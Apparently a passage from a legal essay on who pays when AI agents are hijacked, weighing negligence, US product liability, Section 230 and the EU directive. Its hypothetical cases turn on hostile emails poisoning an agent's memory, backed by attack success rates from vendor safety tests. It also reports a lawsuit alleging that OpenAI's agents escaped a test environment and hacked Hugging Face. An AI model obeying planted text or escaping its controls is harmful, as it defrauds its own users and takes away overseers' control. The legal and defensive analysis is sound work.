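The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic, which reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do what the attacker wants. For browser use, Anthropic tested its models against an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its approach after failing and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, where some competing models failed as much as 92% of the time. VentureBeat covered the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered the July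 card for Opus 5.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | 8.0% alone, 1.4% with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% after 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200; 57.1% after 200 with safeguards | VentureBeat |
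| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Models improved quickly over those months, but the setting in which they worked mattered at least as much. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded more often than not, even with safeguards. The vendor chooses the setting, so a vendor that gives its agent free use of a screen when a narrow payment tool would be enough has accepted a risk that the model's developer had already measured.

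Even with no successful attacks in the 129 browser scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range) if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. They aren't a random sample, because criminals look for whatever the testers missed. Even at a 2% success rate, if 200,000 of a million users each received one hostile email in a year, attackers would compromise 4,000 people, which is the 0.4% in the Hand calculation.

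These tests mostly measure whether an agent obeys hostile text while it is working. Studies of attacks on lasting memory have found much higher success rates, including MEMGHOST's 49% for getting false data saved, so a vendor can't assume that an agent with a good browser score also has a secure memory.

Vendors differ in how much they publish about their models' resistance to prompt injection. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models current in late spring 2026. Anthropic had published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks through connectors, and Google had published nothing on injection for Gemini 3. In a lawsuit, the tenant could demand internal results. A bad result that the vendor ignored would be powerful evidence against it, and a vendor that never tested would struggle to argue that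 it had weighed the risk sensibly.

### Whether an unsolvable problem excuses the vendor

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that it might never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection, an older attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to a database and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but current language models do not separate the two.

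Negligence law requires reasonable care, so a vendor with good defences isn't liable merely because one attack got through. Testing can't cover every possible attack either. The law firm Foley & Lardner points out that a language model accepts almost anything a person can write, which gives attackers an essentially infinite number of inputs to try. The firm still advises companies to test as best they can before release, though it says it is unclear whether failing to test would count as negligence or fall under product liability.

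A lower court in *Dittman* thought employers shouldn't have to spend heavily on security when there was "no true way to prevent data breaches altogether". A dissenting judge replied that a duty doesn't have to prevent all harm to be worth imposing. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania then reversed, holding that the ordinary duty of care already applied and that courts didn't need to weigh the policy considerations afresh.

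The dissenting judge's point is even stronger for personal agents, because an unreliable model is a reason to limit what it can do. Even when a vendor can't make an attack any less likely, it can reduce the resulting loss. The British agency similarly advised developers to design systems assuming that some injections will succeed.

This argument doesn't require a vendor to build the safest possible agent, which would have no access to money. If users value automatic payments at $20 a year each, removing the feature would cost a million users $20 million to prevent $12 million in thefts, so the Hand formula wouldn't require it. A check on new payees would keep nearly all of that value. The admission that prompt injection is unsolved therefore helps a vendor that restricted its agent, but hurts one that knew the model was unreliable and still gave it unrestricted control of a bank account.

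Better models could also weaken a vendor's excuse that current technology couldn't have prevented an attack. If some models now resist nearly all known browser attacks, a vendor that runs its agent on an older or cheaper model can't use that excuse for attacks a better model would have resisted. Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

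### Proving that the missing defence mattered

The tenant must prove carelessness and also show that the missing defence would probably have stopped this particular theft. In the Hand example, the defence cuts the rate from 0.4% to 0.1%, so it would have prevented three attacks in four. That 75% chance meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

Suppose instead that the same $2 million bought a weaker defence, which cut the rate only to 0.25%. Omitting it would still be careless, because it would save $4.5 million, but it would have prevented only 37.5% of the attacks. If the statistics were the only evidence, no victim could prove causation, and the careless vendor would pay nothing. Victims can avoid this by showing how their own attack worked. For example, a log could show whether a source label would have marked the landlord's new details as unverified.

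Many cases will lack a complete log. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always have to look inside an AI system to assign liability. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event itself. That inference is weaker in the tenant's case because, unlike running a red light, paying a landlord's new account is often the right thing to do. It is stronger if the agent sent a large sum to an account that nobody had verified. Lior also thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy their models should bear a share when those companies' choices contribute to the harm.

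### When the thief's crime breaks the chain

The vendor's other argument on causation is that the thief, not the vendor, took the money. In *Dittman*, the court applied a rule from the second Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law. A third person's crime normally relieves a careless defendant of liability, but not if the defendant knew or should have known that its carelessness would probably create an opportunity for such a crime and that someone might take it. On the employees' account, a cybercriminal exploited UPMC's weak security in just the way that could be expected. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a landlord wasn't liable for a crime against tenants, because the danger came from an unpredictable outsider, not from anything the landlord had done.

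This argument is unlikely to help the vendor in the rent case, because theft is the obvious danger of leaving an agent's memory unprotected. It would work better against claims for more remote harm. If a stranger uses the leaked medical records for identity fraud, a court could easily hold the vendor responsible. But if the stranger finds the user's home address in the records and burgles the house, the vendor could argue that preventing burglary is not why anyone secures an agent's memory.

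English courts draw a similar line, though they are slower to hold someone responsible for a stranger's wrongdoing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the owners of an empty cinema weren't liable when vandals set a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings, because the owners didn't know vandals had been getting in. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers who failed to supervise young offenders could be liable for damage the offenders did to a yacht while escaping. A vendor that has received reports of memory poisoning is in a worse position than the cinema's owners.

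Legal experts cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say foreseeability should get easier to prove as incidents accumulate. California's AB 316 stops defendants from simply blaming the AI's autonomy, but they can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the responsibility.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the most prominent American case over the conduct of AI agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment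 and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California relies on statutes about unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

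The case is only loosely relevant to the tenant. The agents attacked Hugging Face and other outsiders, not their own users, and no thief had planted anything in their memory. The complaint also concerns experimental models for which OpenAI had deliberately omitted or removed safeguards it puts in its public products. But if a court finds it foreseeable that agents would attack a stranger without being told to, a vendor will find it harder to argue that a well-known form of theft was unforeseeable.

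### What a successful claim would pay

The tenant's final problem is damage, because many American courts refuse to compensate pure economic loss in negligence. In *Dittman*, however, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania allowed the employees to claim purely financial losses because UPMC's duty came from the general law and not from a contract. The tenant's vendor would answer that securing the memory was part of the service it had contracted to provide. The court also ruled before any trial, so it had to assume that the employees' allegations were true. UPMC later settled, and no jury decided whether its security had been careless.

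Most large data-breach cases end in settlement. In May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p began using an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, to steal data from many organisations that used it. Victims sued Progress and many of those organisations, and a federal court in Massachusetts is handling the cases together. Law360 reports that Cadence Bank agreed in December 2025 to settle negligence claims for $5.25 million. In April 2026, Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or about $12.50 each before legal fees. Both settlements involve companies that used the software, so they are limited evidence of what its maker owes.

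In February 2026, the judge in the MOVEit litigation dismissed all suits filed before 15 August 2023, when Cl0p released the stolen data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026). The judge found that those plaintiffs couldn't plausibly connect any harm to the breach. The user whose medical records went to a stranger could face the same objection until someone misuses them. The tenant would have less trouble showing harm, because a bank statement shows $3,000 gone on a particular day.

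Delta Air Lines' case against the security company CrowdStrike is closer to a claim against a software vendor. A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed computers around the world, and Delta cancelled 7,000 flights. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Gizmodo reports that the judge noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. If that is true, the Hand formula strongly favors Delta, because the test would have cost almost nothing and Delta puts its loss at $550 million. The vendor of a personal agent might be in a similar position if it never tested its product against a published memory attack.

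Delta's claim also shows the limits of such a case. The judge dismissed other claims, including one for product liability, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, and no court appears to have ruled since on whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike maintains that any damages would be in the single-digit millions, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*. The tenant faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. On OpenAI's $20 plan, the tenant could probably recover at most $240 by proving ordinary carelessness. To recover the other $2,760, the tenant would have to prove something worse or persuade a court that the cap was unfair.

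## US product liability for software agents

Under strict product liability, the tenant would not have to prove carelessness, and a vendor's terms of service generally can't bar a claim by a consumer who suffers physical injury. But the agent has to count as a product, and the harm has to be more than lost money. The product requirement is mainly an obstacle for the user injured by the false medicine schedule, while the harm requirement defeats most claims like the tenant's.

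### Whether an agent is a product

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges developed it for objects such as cars and water heaters. The third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property" distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, also count as products when they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible property.

Courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't strictly liable for the information in the book. It also suggested that strict liability might apply to software that fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

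The best-known decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service rather than a product. In May 2025 the court let the product liability claims proceed because it distinguished the app from what the chatbots said. A Florida state court had made the same distinction in 2022, in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. That claim concerned a fault in the app rather than any idea it conveyed.

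Garcia complained about the content of the conversations and about design choices, alleging that the app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The court held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". It reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

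The rent case fits this reasoning better than *Garcia* did, because a bank transfer doesn't express anything and letting unverified mail change the agent's memory is a design choice. The vendor can still argue that it supplies a service rather than a product, since it runs the agent on its own computers, changes it constantly and charges by the month. The user can reply that millions of people get the same software.

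The medicine case is harder, because a wrong dosing time is information, like the entry in the mushroom book. The injured user should therefore base the claim on the agent's memory, which let a stranger write the false entry, rather than on the reminder. People who run OpenClaw probably can't hold its foundation strictly liable, because strict liability applies to commercial sellers and the foundation gives the code away.

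### Rulings since *Garcia*

No appeals court reviewed the decision. In July 2025 the trial court refused to certify an early appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026). In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

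Lawyers disagree about what *Garcia* decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the approach they took to social media, examining each design feature separately. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question remained open. The order calls the app a product, so Chambers seems closer to the text. But the court was only deciding whether the complaint could go forward, and no other court has to follow its ruling.

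California will probably produce the next important rulings. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge in California refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling concerned overlapping proceedings, so it did not address the product question.

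AI companies still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be a product, in suits over a 2025 mass shooting.

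Courts in social media cases have disagreed about whether product liability applies. In 2023 a California state court called Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state held that particular platform features could support product claims. In March 2026 a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but the court was unwilling to extend product liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. An injured person can evidently win a negligence claim even when the court rejects product liability.

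### Two tests for a defective design

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a cracked bottle in an otherwise sound batch. A design defect makes every unit unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a danger.

The tenant should treat the open memory as the defect, since it was there from the start and every user has it. It would be weaker to call the poisoned agent a faulty unit because other users' agents don't contain the false bank details. The vendor supplied the agent exactly as designed, and the thief added the details later. The vendor could even argue that someone had altered the product after it was supplied.

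Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the suits over a teenager's suicide, rely on this test. The tenant can argue that anyone would expect an assistant to distinguish its user's words from a stranger's. This argument is more convincing for a disguised order than for the landlord's new details, which might have fooled a human assistant too.

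California limits the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's Supreme Court held that jurors shouldn't use the test when they need experts to explain how a complex design should have behaved. A vendor will argue that an AI agent's memory is such a design. The test also makes an unchanged product easier to defend as more people learn that strangers can fool agents, because ordinary consumers then expect less safety.

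The alternative is the risk-utility test, which weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. Under the third Restatement, the plaintiff normally must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Source labels and a confirmation step for new payees are good candidates, since they would probably have stopped the theft and left the agent almost as useful.

That evidence is much the same as in a negligence case, so strict liability may help less than its name suggests. But the jury judges the product, so a vendor can't escape liability by showing that it followed a sensible process, and a vendor is generally liable for a defective component it bought from someone else. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.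 The vendor, which has the test results, would therefore have to justify leaving the memory open, and the injured user wouldn't need to estimate how often attacks succeed.

### Warnings that users can't act on

Vendors already warn users that agents make mistakes, and a vendor could easily add that hostile emails may influence an agent's memory. Under the second Restatement, a product isn't defective if it carries a warning and is safe when the user follows it. But a user can follow a general warning about prompt injection only by checking every action or disconnecting the agent from their email or bank account, which would defeat the purpose of the agent.

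Under the Third Restatement, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so, and a warning that leaves much of the danger in place isn't a substitute. A warning about prompt injection should therefore protect a vendor from liability only for the risk that remains after reasonable design changes. It shouldn't excuse a vendor whose agent paid an unverified account if a simple check would have stopped the payment.

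A warning can still be useful before the user connects anything. The injured user might argue that they would have kept medical instructions out of the agent if the company had described the risk honestly. Garcia similarly alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers, and the court accepted that claim at that early stage.

Failure-to-warn claims can easily fail on causation. Under the Florida rules that the *Garcia* court described, a plaintiff who didn't read the product's warning, or who already knew the danger, can't show that a better warning would have mattered. So a vendor would ask whether the user read the set-up screens, and most users would have to admit that they clicked through them. The user's best reply is that the vendor put the warning where hardly anyone would see it.

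### The economic loss rule

The economic loss rule is a larger obstacle for the tenant than any of these. Under this rule, a buyer generally can't use product liability to recover money lost because a product worked badly, unless the defect also injured a person or damaged other property. The buyer has to rely on the contract instead.

The US Supreme Court gave the standard explanation for why product liability generally excludes purely financial losses in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Faulty turbines on supertankers had damaged only themselves, and the companies operating the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The court thought that businesses could bargain over a product's performance and accept a weaker warranty for a lower price. It also worried that claims for lost income would have no natural limit. Physical injury is different because its cost can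 overwhelm a victim, and people don't sensibly bargain over it in advance.

This reasoning fits a dispute over supertankers better than the tenant's case, because nobody offered the tenant a stronger promise at a higher price, and the contract may limit compensation to $240. The worry about endless claims is also weak when one thief has taken one known sum. But courts apply the rule to consumers too. In *Casa Clara v. Charley Toppino* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court held that homeowners couldn't sue a concrete supplier in tort over bad concrete that was ruining their houses, because it had damaged nothing else.

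The tenant could argue that the money was "other property". If a defective safe let a burglar take banknotes, the owner would have lost something separate from the safe. But a bank balance is legally only a debt the bank owes its customer, and courts usually class its loss as economic.

The exceptions vary widely by state. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), California's Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim against a supplier that had lied about its parts. A vendor that knowingly made false statements about its agent's security could therefore lose the rule's protection. Some states make exceptions for duties that exist independently of the contract, as Pennsylvania did for the employees in *Dittman*.

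In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), the Florida Supreme Court confined the economic loss rule to product liability. A Florida court that followed *Garcia* and called an agent a product would help the user with the medicine injury but bring the tenant's claim within the rule. The tenant might do better there by arguing that the agent is a service and suing for negligence.

The four invented cases would probably turn out as follows.

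| Case | Loss | Strict product liability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Bodily injury | Available if the agent is a product and the design was defective |
| Photos | Files with no market price | Uncertain, and probably worth little |
| Medical records | Privacy | Usually unavailable without a physical injury |
| Rent | $3,000 | Usually barred |

Liability for the photos is uncertain because courts disagree about whether data is property that can suffer physical damage. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that a company whose computers lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data wasn't tangible property, after customers claimed that AOL's software had disrupted their computers. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so their rulings are only a rough guide to product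 liability.

In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), the Supreme Court treated a net and a small boat that the first owner had added to a fishing vessel as other property. This suggests that photos a user adds to an agent's storage are also other property, though a vendor that stored them might argue that they were part of its product. Even if the user wins, courts usually award the cost of repair or replacement and seldom compensate for sentimental value, so the award might cover little more than an attempt to recover the files.

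The leaked records fit product liability poorly because the user has no bodily injury and the records still exist. If a criminal later uses them to take money, that loss is economic too.

### Whether Section 230 protects the vendor

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. A vendor could argue that the thief wrote the false bank details and the agent merely stored them.

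To succeed with a Section 230 defense, the vendor would have to establish that it is a provider or user of an interactive computer service, that the plaintiff's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that someone else provided that information (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*).

People suing AI companies usually dispute the last point, because a chatbot writes its own words. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* found that no court had explicitly extended the protection to text that generative AI produced. Character.AI didn't raise the defence in *Garcia*, according to Fortune (2025). In *Bouck v. Meta*, in March 2026, a California federal judge denied Meta protection at an early stage because its AI had allegedly written parts of scammers' investment advertisements. On the same day, the judge protected Meta in *Suddeth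 v. Meta*, where the victims complained only that its algorithms had spread similar advertisements. In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* because the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such claims under state law.

*Bouck* helps the tenant less than it appears to. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading the ruling as applying to new material rather than text that a model repeats word for word. The planted account number came entirely from the thief, and the agent may have saved it unchanged.

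The tenant should instead argue that the claim has nothing to do with publishing, because the loss came from a payment the vendor's software made, not from anyone reading the email. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a speed-display filter that had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast, because the claim concerned Snap's own design. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that Section 230 can protect generative AI platforms, and cites a Supreme Court decision that described Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive, but that description is hard to apply to an agent that transfers $3,000.

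This defence is stronger against the injured user, because the agent did pass a stranger's false information to a reader. Garcia's approach helps the user again, since a complaint about how the memory works is separate from one about the words themselves.

Section 230 probably helps vendors most when malicious add-ons cause the harm. A California federal judge held that it barred claims that Google had falsely advertised an app store full of scam apps as safe, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. A vendor that merely hosts other companies' add-ons could make a similar argument.

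### Legislation

California's AB 316 has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence since 1 January 2026. It doesn't create a new right to sue and, as Yao points out, it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

The statute would change little in the rent case, because the vendor would more naturally blame the thief than the agent's autonomy. It could also hurt users. If a poisoned agent sends malicious files to the tenant's friends and they sue, the tenant can't plead the agent's autonomy either, having "used" the system. Judges may reject an autonomy defense even without a statute. In *Bouck*, Meta said that software had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements, and the judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software.

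The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help the tenant far more. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. As introduced, it covers financial injury as well as physical harm, and it restricts contract terms that limit a developer's liability. Those two provisions would remove the obstacles that now leave the tenant with a small contractual payment, though the tenant would still have to prove a defect.

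Other federal proposals would reduce the states' role. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't abolish state tort law by itself. AB 316 is a more likely target than ordinary product liability law, because it singles out AI, while product liability law applies to every manufacturer. A broad federal statute could displace both, and what victims lost would depend on whether Congress gave them a federal claim in exchange.

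## EU strict liability for defective software

In the United States, the user with the false medicine schedule has to persuade a court that an agent is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces rules from 1985, settles that point by defining software as a product. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, and the vendor can't cap its liability or pay less because a thief was also to blame. But victims can claim compensation for only some kinds of harm, which don't normally include the theft of money.

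### Which agents the new rules cover

The new directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software and doesn't provide compensation for lost data. The new directive originally said 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. That left products launched on that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected the date in May 2026.

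OpenAI extended dots to European Plus subscribers on 2 December, a week before the new rules began to apply, so a user who suffers harm in 2027 may have only the old directive to rely on. Under the European Commission's general guidance on product rules, however, companies place each individual item on the market separately, so a toaster sold in 2027 is new even if the model dates from 2020. Someone who subscribes in January could argue that their own agent was likewise placed on the market after the new rules began to apply. OpenAI would answer that all its users share one continuous service, which it first offered before the deadline, and the directive doesn't settle the question.

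A software update may also bring an older product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Under recital 40, part of a preamble that guides courts without binding them, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release on the day of the change. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates, alters or worsens a hazard. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies of this possibility.

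A routine security patch wouldn't meet this test. Giving bank access to an assistant that previously only sorted mail probably would, unless the vendor's first risk assessment had already anticipated payments. To rely on that exception, the vendor would have to show the court a document proving that it had considered the danger. Recital 40 also mentions continuous learning by AI systems, but an agent that saves a landlord's new account number still does the same job, so planted false information alone is unlikely to make it a new product.

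The same rules apply whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and a vendor will argue that a wrong dosing time is information. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product, even though the column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The injured user should therefore base the claim on the design of the memory rather than on the reminder, as in the United States.

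Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. That probably protects the foundation behind OpenClaw, since the recitals treat supply by non-profit organisations as non-commercial in principle. A company that builds OpenClaw into a paid assistant is liable for defects in OpenClaw as well as in its own code. Offering a free plan doesn't exempt a commercial vendor, because the directive covers products that a business gives away, and supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

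The vendor is liable as the manufacturer even if another company built the agent, because anyone who puts their name on a product counts as its manufacturer. The developer of a separate model is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective, as is the maker of a defective add-on that the vendor integrated or approved. Liability is then joint and several. Merely making it technically possible to connect an add-on doesn't count as approving it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home might still have a claim against the company that sold them the model, but only by showing that the model itself was defective, and the open memory is part of OpenClaw, not the model.

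### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, so a particular user's knowledge of prompt injection doesn't matter. Unlike the Third Restatement in the United States, the directive doesn't require the victim to identify a safer design, but evidence that a simple check would have stopped the attack would help the victim's case.

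Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must consider, and several seem to fit personal agents well. They include the product's ability to keep learning after its release, the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, and cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. According to recital 32, a maker that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A vendor therefore has little protection if it argues that its agent was fine when it shipped and picked up the false dosing times later.

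The vendor's better argument is that everyone knows AI assistants make mistakes. But the test is how much safety people are "entitled" to expect. A court decides that, and it can be more than people have learned to accept. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Nobody is entitled to expect perfect security, though, so an agent that labelled the source of every memory and asked before acting on doubtful ones might not be defective just because an ingenious attacker succeeded. A judge still has to decide how much safety was enough, so, as in the United States, much of the evidence will be the same as in a negligence case.

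The rule on when a product's safety is assessed favours the user. Courts normally judge a product by the standards of the day it left the maker's control, and a maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A vendor that runs an agent in the cloud effectively keeps control throughout, so the level of safety it must provide rises as defences improve. Article 7 limits this a little, since the release of a better product or an update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

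### How the victim proves it

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Before this directive, a victim without access to the vendor's systems would have had almost no chance of doing so.

The user with the false schedule might have a hospital report and a screenshot of the saved dosing times. If these make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the results of its own attack tests and the log showing when the agent saved the entry. Under the recitals, this includes documents that the vendor has to compile specially. The court must protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. If the vendor fails to comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

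The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the user suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A reminder at the wrong hour is a less obvious malfunction, because the agent acted exactly as its stored memory specified.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage typically follows from such a defect. In the earlier negligence example, the missing defence would have stopped only 37.5% of attacks. The presumption would help those victims because the vendor would have to raise that figure to rebut it.

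A further presumption applies when a case remains excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure. The victim then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Under Recital 48, which gives AI as an example, the victim does not have to explain how the system works. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed easier thresholds for this presumption, and questions whether the directive allows them to.

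The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also ask the court to order the user to hand over evidence, which in a memory-poisoning case would mean the user's inbox. A user who has deleted the hostile email may have a weaker claim.

### Known flaws and missing updates

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. The defence seems close to useless for memory poisoning, because Johann Rehberger had published his account of planted memories in ChatGPT by September 2024.

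The development risk defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, so a vendor can't rely on it just because nobody knows how to solve a known problem. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify which. The English High Court, applying the 1985 directive, held the suppliers liable because the risk itself was known. A vendor can still argue that its product isn't defective because people aren't entitled to expect what no one can build. The case suggests that this argument can fail too, though later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a maker could have avoided the danger.

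Countries may drop the defence. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

Another defence covers defects that arose after the product's release. It isn't available if the defect was caused by software, or a missing security update, within the manufacturer's control. The directive makes the manufacturer liable if the lack of a necessary update causes covered harm, but it doesn't require anyone to issue updates. A passage in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, treats the two laws as complementary, with the Act supplying the duty to update.

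Memory poisoning makes it harder to say what counts as a sufficient update. A patch that stops new emails from writing to the agent's memory does not remove entries planted earlier. A user harmed after such a patch could argue that the agent was still unsafe until the vendor had also removed suspicious entries, or at least shown them to the user. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in court, but it follows fairly naturally from a duty that concerns the safety of the product rather than the quality of the patch.

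### The thief, the user and the contract

Under Article 13, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party whose act, together with a defect, caused the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. American courts reach a similar result only after asking whether the crime was foreseeable.

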